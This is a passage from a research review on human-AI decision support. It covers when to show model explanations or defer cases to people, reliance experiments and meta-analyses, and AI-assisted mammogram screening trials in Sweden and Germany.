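Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, always showed the model's answer and let the system choose the explanations. Their participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the clues appear word by word, from obscure to easy, and players try to answer before their opponents. The system could turn four kinds of help on or off for each question:

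- the model's other guesses, with its confidence in each
- similar questions from the training data
- highlighted words in the question, and optionally in the similar questions
- a color that signaled whether to answer now or wait

Nobody knew in advance which combination would suit which player. The system learned this during play with a *bandit* method, which favors whatever has worked so far but still tries alternatives in case they work better.

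Twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions each, and 20 experienced players competed in a tournament of 144 questions. The score rewarded early correct answers. The experienced players scored higher with selected explanations than with all of them, and higher than the model playing alone. Crowdworkers with selected explanations roughly matched the model and scored only slightly higher than crowdworkers who saw all the explanations. With 20 crowdworkers spread over five displays, one or two strong players could have produced a difference of that size.

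The system tended to show experts the list of other guesses at first, and settled on highlighting words in the question only after about 60 questions. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that the list was easier to interpret and that players needed practice with the other explanations. If so, a short experiment may favor whichever explanation is easiest to learn.

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to decide whether each person should see a model's answer, a summary of experts' opinions or nothing. Thirty people classified animal pictures, which the researchers had altered so that each kind of help failed on different animals. The better of two versions of the method led to significantly fewer errors than showing any one of the three every time. Another 50 people answered exam questions on four subjects. Most did better with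 an early language model's answers than alone, and choosing what to show each person did only as well as showing the answers every time.

Choosing help for each person is therefore useful when the best kind of help varies from case to case, as the researchers had arranged in the animal task. Both systems also need quick feedback on whether the person was right. A quiz can provide that, but a clinic may not find out for months whether a deferred mammogram showed cancer.

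### Teaching with examples

Teaching people when to take advice leaves the choice to them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, studied people who could answer a question themselves or hand it to a model. Here the person defers to the model instead of the model deferring to the person, but she still has to compare her own accuracy with the model's, as the ideal deferral rule does.

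An algorithm picks the teaching examples one at a time, each time adding the one that would prevent the most mistakes by an assumed learner who applies each lesson to similar cases. With a simulated learner who behaved exactly this way, four examples raised accuracy on a set of small photographs from 91.0% to 96.3%.

Real people needed a longer lesson. For each example, they answered a question about two Wikipedia paragraphs, then saw the right answer and the model's answer. Next they saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of similar questions. Finally, they wrote down a rule for when to use the model and could consult that rule later.

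The researchers simulated the model to be always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others, so that the right lessons would be clear. They split 150 crowdworkers into three groups of 50. One group had lessons with nine examples chosen by the algorithm. Another had lessons built on LIME, the feature attribution method, without the contrasting examples or the word lists. The third had no lessons but, unlike the other two, could see the model's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then faced 15 questions, of which the model got 7 right. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how well the words of an answer match those of the right one.

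| | Chosen examples | LIME lessons | No lessons, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people gave to the model | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

People taught with the chosen examples did as well overall as people who could see the model's answer. They were better at recognizing questions they could answer themselves, but not at recognizing which ones to hand over. The model scored only 50.7 on the questions they handed over, compared with the roughly 46.7 it would have scored on questions handed over at random, since 46.7 was its score when working alone.

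Half of the 50 people taught with chosen examples wrote the lessons the researchers had intended, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group. Others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. People who wrote the intended lessons scored 62.8, and the others scored 53.5. The lessons may not explain the whole difference, because someone who reads the examples carefully probably also reads the questions carefully.

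### Teaching with regions described in words

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method in which people don't have to work out the rule themselves. The method first collects people's unaided answers and records when they follow the model. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases, called *regions*, where following or ignoring the model would most improve on what people already do, so it skips regions where they already make the right choice.

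A language model describes each region in words. The system then looks for cases outside the region that seem to fit the description and cases inside that don't, and uses them to have the model revise the description. For one set of road pictures, the first description was of highways at night in various kinds of weather. After a comparison with a busy city street at night, the model added that the highways had little traffic.

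In each lesson, participants judged one case from a region and learned whether they and the model were right. They then saw the region's description, how accurate people and the model were there, and more pictures or questions from it. In the first task, participants decided whether a blurred road picture contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model that newer ones have far surpassed. Each group had 50 people. Some participants also saw the rule, such as "ignore AI answer", beside new cases that fell into a region.

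| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with the model's answer | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the answer, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the answer and the rule, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the answer and the rule, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over the model's answer alone, a significant gain (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8. In a separate calculation on stored road pictures, following the rules exactly would have given about 82% accuracy, so people may have gained nearly all the accuracy these rules could provide.

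It is less certain that the descriptions caused the gain. Another group practiced on examples from regions found by an older method, with feedback but no descriptions, and got 80.4% right. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this was not a significant improvement over no lessons. But the difference between 80.4% and 82.6% could also easily be due to chance, so practice with feedback may explain much of the benefit.

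The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the model was too much better than the participants and its written explanations were too convincing. When either the person or the model is much better on almost all questions, there is little to learn about when to switch between them. Showing the rule without lessons appeared to lower accuracy by about 5 points, but this was not significant after correction.

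*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examined why such teaching fails with language models. After lessons on a model's typical failures, people were better at predicting its mistakes on questions from 10 subjects but worse on questions from 4. One possible reason is that people struggle to tell whether a new question fits a description. A category like "questions that need several steps of reasoning" is much vaguer than "highway at night," which is easy to recognize in a picture.

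### Rules that people write

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) studied content moderation in which people write the rules for when a model may act. A moderator might decide, for example, that the model can remove comments containing certain slurs but must leave the rest for human review. Together, these rules form a deferral rule that people can read.

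This makes the deferral simple to explain. A comment came to the moderator because no rule allowed the model to handle it. She can also add a rule if too many easy comments reach her, or delete one if the model makes mistakes under it. But whoever writes the rules must first know where the model is reliable. The crowdworkers in the 2021 teaching experiment often got this wrong, even with a model that was either always right or always wrong on each topic.

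### Deciding for people or teaching them

Selective display relieves people of judging when to consider the model's advice, which many people do badly. It also works from the first case, without training the user. But a system that has learned from the average person's mistakes can't account for private information, such as what a doctor has just heard from the patient's family. Noti and Chen's method partly avoids this problem, because a person's first estimate reflects whatever they know, but the person has to spend time making that estimate on every case.

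Teaching lets the doctor combine a general lesson about the model with what she knows about the patient, but she has to remember the lesson and recognize the cases it applies to. The hospital also has to teach her again whenever an update changes the model's weaknesses. Software that selects what to show her needs new data after such an update, but she doesn't need new lessons to use it.

The traffic-light study comes closest to comparing the two approaches, because it tested the same rules both as lessons beforehand and as advice beside each picture. The results, 82.6% and 81.4%, are too close to show which works better. The advice was also not true selective display, because people saw the model's answer even when they were advised to ignore it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians, withholding bad predictions prevented most of the damage to diagnosis, which suggests that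 hiding a bad prediction may be safer than warning against it.

A deferral system could also use the described regions to explain why it hands over a case. If it defers night-time highway pictures because people are better at them than the model, it could show that reason beside the picture. The explanation would be in terms the person already understands and would give her a reason to trust her own judgment. She would not have to remember a lesson or work out whether it applies, because the system would have matched the picture to the region.

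## Experiments in which the person decides every case, and the reviews that pool them

In most experiments on explanations, the person sees the model's answer on every case, with or without an explanation, and makes the final decision, so there is no deferral. The cases include many easy ones, and the model is right on most of them.

The average result of such an experiment depends on how often the model was right, so it is a poor guide to deferred cases. Experiments that report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice are more useful, because a reader can reweight the results to match the share of right advice on deferred cases.

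Reweighting gives only a rough answer. People who see a model fail half the time probably learn to follow it less. Mistakes on hard cases may also be harder to spot than mistakes on easy ones. The participants also saw no deferral status, and seeing it made people more accurate in the wildlife experiment.

### When people and the model are equally accurate

Several early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* points out that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than the person and the model together. For example, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with help from a model that got 87% right by itself. Anything that persuades people to follow such a model raises their score, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

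Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were mostly positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, with about 100 in each group.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
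|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Model alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone, in a pilot test | 87% | 85% | 67% |

One group had no help, and another saw the model's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups saw one of these explanations as well:

- an explanation of the model's answer
- explanations of its two most likely answers
- an "adaptive" version, which explained the second answer only when the model's confidence was below a threshold

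For the reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by LIME, the feature attribution method. Another group saw adaptive highlights chosen by a researcher. For the LSAT, the explanations were short arguments adapted from a preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so a researcher wrote an equally polished argument for each wrong one.

People who saw the model's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people alone or the model alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews they got 89% right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the model. People who also saw an explanation of the model's answer got 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the answer and confidence in any task, including the researcher's highlights, although more people called those useful than LIME's (53% compared with 38% on the beer reviews).

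Two effects roughly cancelled out in these averages. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is unsurprising, because the explanations presented the best case for whatever the model had answered, and the LSAT arguments for wrong answers were written to sound as good as the others. Highlights could also lead people to stop reading too soon, for example when a review ended badly but only its opening praise was highlighted. In a sample of participants' own descriptions, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning.

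The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy on the model's mistakes by about 5%. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants got feedback after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the model fail on obvious cases and then trusted it less readily. People are less likely to notice a model's failures this way on deferred cases, which are harder and may bring no feedback for months.

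#### The low-confidence half

In this experiment, the reviews closest to deferred cases are the half on which the model's confidence was below the median. In each of the two review tasks, the model was right on 18 of these 25 reviews and on 24 of the other 25. The adaptive version showed evidence for both answers on the low-confidence half, and people agreed with the model less often on those reviews than when they saw evidence only for its answer. Their overall accuracy did not improve.

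Less agreement with the model was not enough to raise accuracy, because most of its answers were right. With two possible answers, each extra disagreement adds a correct decision if the model is wrong and removes one if it is right. The model gave 18 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so an explanation that makes people disagree more must raise the rate of disagreement at least 2.6 times as much on the wrong answers as on the right ones, or accuracy falls. Evidence for both sides apparently made people doubt the model in general, without showing them well enough which answers to doubt.

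The benefit of showing people the model's confidence may not carry over to deferral. Some participants reported accepting the model's answer only above a certain confidence, usually between 80% and 100%. A deferral rule that uses the model's confidence already applies such a threshold and hands over only the low-confidence cases, so the displayed confidence helps the person much less in telling good advice from bad.

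### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI partly because they choose to save effort. Many people will accept the answer without checking the explanation or solving the case themselves if both take equally long, but more will check if checking is much quicker.

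Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where people also found the right exit more often, but did not measurably reduce it in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. When the same path appeared as written directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions as much as they did without an explanation. In a small follow-up, the program colored everything after the wall blue, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

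People solving mazes also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, by contrast, a bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts. The results may differ because someone who makes the effort can check a maze path quickly, but not a verdict about a factual claim.

The maze experiments don't show that explanations help most on deferred cases, even though those cases are also hard. A large maze is hard only because the search takes a long time, whereas many deferred cases lack the evidence needed to check an answer. The simulated AI's errors were also unusually easy to catch, since every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The experiments are good evidence that explanations help when they make errors easy to spot, and such explanations may be possible for some deferred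 cases, such as a contract question that depends on a single clause.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos kept the explanations the same but changed how people got to see them. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten ingredients, then choose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace. Its explanation showed how much each suggested substitute would cut the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

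Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from research on medical diagnosis for anything that interrupts a quick, habitual judgment. Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

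| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| If the AI were right half the time | about 44% | about 40% | about 47% |

Across all the meals, cognitive forcing made no difference. It helped when the AI was wrong and probably hurt a little when the AI was right. The last row reweights the results for a model that is right on only half the cases, as might happen after deferral. Cognitive forcing then does best, and showing the explanation at once is worse than giving no help. The reweighting assumes that people would react to the less reliable AI in the same way, which probably makes both kinds of help look worse than they would be.

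The second row is also relevant to a system that defers exactly the cases the model gets wrong. On the meals the AI got wrong, people without help did far better than either group with help. Cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the performance people lost by seeing the AI's suggestion.

The experiment cannot show what the explanations contributed, because nobody saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people liked and trusted the system less when it helped them avoid its mistakes. If a clinic let its staff choose the display, they might therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

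They checked whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, which psychologists measure with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised accuracy on the complete answer, including the substitute ingredient, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such effort. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. On the easier question of which ingredient to replace, both groups gained by a similar amount. The difference between the groups may therefore appear only when finding the right answer takes several steps.

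### Medical and parole decisions

The participants in these three studies were not specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of explanations for clinicians, rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant. The conditions came in that order, so any benefit from practice would have favored the heat map.

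A benefit on average can also hide what happens when the AI's advice is wrong, which matters for deferral. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so more agreement with the AI always meant higher accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have a different effect, and that effect may well determine whether explanations are worth showing for deferred cases.

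Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart about the model's record instead of its reasoning. They had 48 non-experts decide whether to grant parole, both alone and with AI recommendations, in varying order. In one condition, the recommendations came with a chart that showed, as a warning, how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. With the chart, people's decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. Compared with the recommendations by themselves, adding the chart improved fairness only marginally, though people also performed the task better.

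The bias figures came from a random number generator and did not describe a real model, so the chart probably worked as a reminder to watch for bias, not as information about which recommendations to reject.

### What the pooled analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

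On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average these teams did not achieve complementary performance.

Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on both. That conclusion goes too far for explanations, because the analysis treated them all as one category. A path that exposes a wrong exit counted the same as highlighted words that make a wrong answer more convincing. If one kind helps and another does harm, the average can be close to zero. The experiments also varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few to test whether explanations work better in some settings than others.

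Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. The team beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same display for different tasks. For photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the team 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust someone else's answer.

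This looks encouraging for deferral, since a good deferral rule selects cases on which the person is better. It is compatible with the calculation for group C, where showing the model's answer would probably lower the person's accuracy, because the size of the person's advantage matters. For the bird photographs, assuming independent errors, people had to be about 1.6 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one to gain from the advice. In group C, they would have to be 5.7 times as likely.

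The review contains very little direct evidence on deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

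#### A newer analysis of generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled studies again, this time using AI agents to search for them, read them and extract the results. The version of October 26, 2026 covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of which were not in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself.

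This time, gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). The paper reports no such link for the stricter comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In decision tasks, the AI alone was clearly more accurate than people, so explanations that merely persuaded people to follow it would have produced the same pattern. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for the number they made.

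The encouraging result about people who are better than the AI did not clearly recur. Teams did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. This weakens the case for showing people the AI's answers on well-chosen deferred cases, where the person should be the stronger of the two, although the finding again depends on a small subset of experiments.

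Gains over people alone were larger when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when they did not divide the work (*p* = 0.005). Results were also better relative to the stronger of the two (*p* = 0.031). This supports deferral only indirectly, because deferral hands over whole cases rather than parts of a task.

The automated method has its own weaknesses. A second AI agent re-examined samples of the decisions and agreed with 90% of those made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. It found no errors in the statistics taken from 30 papers. The researchers' own checks were similarly small. Reported gains over people alone also tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

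### Written reasoning from language models

Current language models often produce a *chain of thought*, text that works through a problem before the final answer. Many products show users this text or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that such text is a poor explanation because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and because its form resembles careful human thought, which can make the model look like an expert worth deferring to. They recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons.

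This argument rests on earlier research, not an experiment, and Lack and colleagues note that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment supports part of their concern, since the display with reasoning and verdicts did harm when the verdict was wrong and the quotes alone did not. But advising against all written reasons would also rule out a reason that quotes the relevant line of a report, which the reader can check however the model produced it.

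There is less evidence on whether novices and experts react differently to written reasons. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through crowdwork sites benefited less from AI than other participants (*p* < 0.001). The two groups also worked on different tasks, so expertise may not explain the difference. The analysis examined each factor separately, so it cannot show whether explanations in particular help one group more. Novices are presumably easier to persuade and have more to learn, so an explanation could raise or lower their accuracy more than it would an expert's.

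### When a team can beat both of its members

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out exactly when a person who sees a model's advice is more accurate than both the model and their own first answers. It describes each case with three digits, which record whether the person's first answer, the model's answer and the person's final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). In a 101 case, for example, the person was right at first, the model was wrong, and the person kept the right answer.

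Suppose the person never changes an answer that the model agrees with. The team then beats both members exactly when

$$P(101) > P(010) \quad\text{and}\quad P(011) > P(100).$$

When the person overrules the model, she must be right more often than wrong, or the team does no better than the model. When she switches to the model's answer, the switch must be right more often than wrong, or she would have done at least as well alone. If people sometimes abandon an answer that the model shares, both conditions need a correction:

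$$P(101) - P(010) > P(110) - P(001),$$
$$P(011) - P(100) > P(110) - P(001).$$

Because these conditions follow from counting the cases, they hold for any display and any explanation, and they cannot be used to predict which explanation will satisfy them.

Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of results in which clinicians gave an answer, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and answered again. The last two columns below, calculated from the counts in the paper, cover only the cases where either the clinician's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

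| Task | First answer right | AI right | Final answer right | Kept own right answer | Adopted AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding, on video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
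| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

In the last three tasks, the clinicians' final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI's. These are also the three tasks where their first answers were already more accurate than the AI's. This pattern matches the 2024 meta-analysis, but the agreement is only suggestive because there are just seven results, and three of them come from one large study.

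In the four failures, the clinicians kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers when the AI disagreed. They did worse than the AI because they also rejected most of its right answers. Campagner and colleagues describe these failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but their counts suggest nearly the opposite. The clinicians showed underreliance, whereas the participants in the meal experiment mostly showed overreliance. A more persuasive explanation might have helped these clinicians, at least on tasks where the AI was better.

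The same counts show how selectively clinicians changed their answers. In six of the seven tasks, they were between 1.5 and 2.8 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio would be far too low for group C, which requires 5.7. The orthopedists who read the spinal X-rays reached about 8, but this figure comes from only seven doctors and 97 disagreements. They also corrected 10 of the 14 mistakes that the AI had made too, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the image a second time.

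#### Correlated errors

A person and a model can gain less from working together if they fail on the same cases. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4, and someone who always picked the better answer would get about 96 right. If both are wrong on 15, that person could get at most 85. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people's errors overlapped most with the model's on the book reviews, where the model's answer and confidence raised accuracy by only about 2% relative to people alone. On the LSAT, where the errors overlapped less, the relative gain was 20%.

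In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a threshold for the correlation between the two team members' errors. They argue that above this threshold, no rule that combines the members' answers and confidence levels can beat the better member. The team accuracy their theory predicted was close to the actual accuracy on two sets of everyday photographs.

The threshold is less reliable. It depends on the assumption that when errors are highly correlated, confidence no longer indicates who is right in a disagreement. Without that assumption, a gain is still possible as long as the two members sometimes disagree. The formula also works only when both members are barely better than guessing. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, the text gives a threshold of 0.8, while the formula gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu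 say the formula needs further terms at high accuracy, but a designer could not use it as it stands.

Neither meta-analysis reports how correlated the errors were, so the pooled results cannot test the idea, but the clinical counts can test it to some extent. For the knee MRI scans, the errors of the clinicians and the AI were almost uncorrelated (0.04), yet the team did worse than the AI alone. For the colorectal lesions, the correlation was 0.36, and the team did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The radiologists reading the knee scans made more mistakes that the AI could have corrected, but they adopted its right answer in only 16% of those cases.

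## Deployed systems: what the person sees, and what happened

A clinic that installs screening software usually changes several things at once, including how many people read each scan, what they know about it beforehand and what appears on the screen. A study of such a clinic involves real patients, whereas the tests of CoDoC replayed past readings and Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases. It can show whether the new routine works better than the old one, but it seldom shows what an explanation contributed, because usually nobody uses the same system without one.

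### How two screening programs route mammograms

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, particularly MASAI, a randomized trial in southwest Sweden, and PRAIM, the German study of the Vara viewer. In both screening programs, two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

In MASAI, software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) explains how the score determined how many readers each scan had and what the display showed them. The last column of the table shows how many cancers radiologists found among the first 40,000 women in this group.

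| Score | Share of scans | Readers | What they saw | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | Score | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | Score, then marked regions | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | Score, then marked regions | 72.3 |

The score appeared in the worklist and beside the image from the start. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had looked at the scan without them and switched them on. Scans with a score of 7 or lower had no marks, because the researchers wanted to avoid distracting radiologists or causing false alarms. The software also flagged the 1% of scans with the highest scores. Radiologists were told to recall the women with flagged scans for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

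In PRAIM, two radiologists read each scan, as they would have without the software. A radiologist saw the software's "normal" tag before she opened a scan, but she saw an alert and its marked region only after she had judged the scan harmless. She then accepted or rejected the suggestion. If either radiologist found a scan suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

Both systems show the marked region only after the radiologist has formed her own view, much like the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. But the Swedish score and the German tag are visible from the start, so even her first look is not independent of the software.

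The Swedish system assigns a second reader to the scans with the highest estimated risk. Like the German system, it does not defer cases in the strict sense. Its rule also does not compare the software with the radiologists, as learning to defer would.

### What happened in the Swedish trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, which screening did not find and which were discovered before the next round or within two years of the last one.

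| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

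Because women were assigned at random, the new procedure as a whole very probably caused the increase in detection. But the procedure had many parts. Most scans had one reader instead of two, and the readers knew the score, could switch on the marks, and were instructed to recall the women with the highest scores. No group had the same routing without the marks, so nobody knows how many of the 76 additional cancers the marks helped to find.

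Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Showing the score could plausibly help people judge an unusual mix of cases, which participants did badly when they sorted galaxies for Pesenti and colleagues. The trial's results are consistent with such an effect but don't isolate it.

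Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose scans the software had flagged as in the top 1%. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 flagged women they recalled had cancer.

That earlier analysis found only a 20% increase in detection. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software over time, partly by finding out which of the women they recalled had cancer. The difference could also be due to chance, because the earlier estimate was compatible with any increase from zero to 50%.

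### What happened in the German study

PRAIM was much larger, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists, but it was observational. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the Vara viewer. The radiologists chose when to use it, so Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for those choices, and the correction makes a large difference.

| Per 1,000 women | With Vara | Without Vara |
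|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction accounts for which radiologists read a scan and whether the software classed it as normal. It gives the most weight to scans that, given those two factors, were about equally likely to end up in either group. The corrected figures show 17.6% more cancers found and slightly fewer recalls, whereas the uncorrected ones show clearly more recalls. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods. But none of these methods could fully correct for unrecorded reasons why a scan ended up in one group, such as a radiologist changing viewers because the scan looked worrying.

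The figures on the alerts are more direct evidence of what the software contributed. It classed 3,959 scans in the AI group as highly suspicious and showed an alert for 2,233 of them after a radiologist had judged the scan harmless. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have found some of them. Only follow-up can show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer.

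The alert prompts the radiologist to think again and shows her where to look. The study did not include a version without the marked region, which could have separated these two effects. Alerts also appear only when the model is confident, so we can learn little from them about deferred cases.

The untagged scans are the closest thing to deferred cases in this study. Radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on them, compared with 16 seconds on scans tagged normal. The difference may come from the scans themselves, because scans that are easy for the software are probably easy for people too. Eisemann and colleagues do not separately compare accuracy on the untagged scans with and without the viewer.

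They calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls 15% lower, and more than half of the readings would have been unnecessary. Leaving those scans to the AI would be true deferral, but the calculation is another evaluation by replay.

### Software that the readers cannot see

A study that hides the software's output from the radiologists comes closer to showing the effect of routing alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which scans above a certain AI risk score went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected them. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists did.

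Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase may have been larger in MASAI because its readers could see the scores and marks. But they also point out that the studies used different software, so comparing 29% with 4% does not measure the display's effect.

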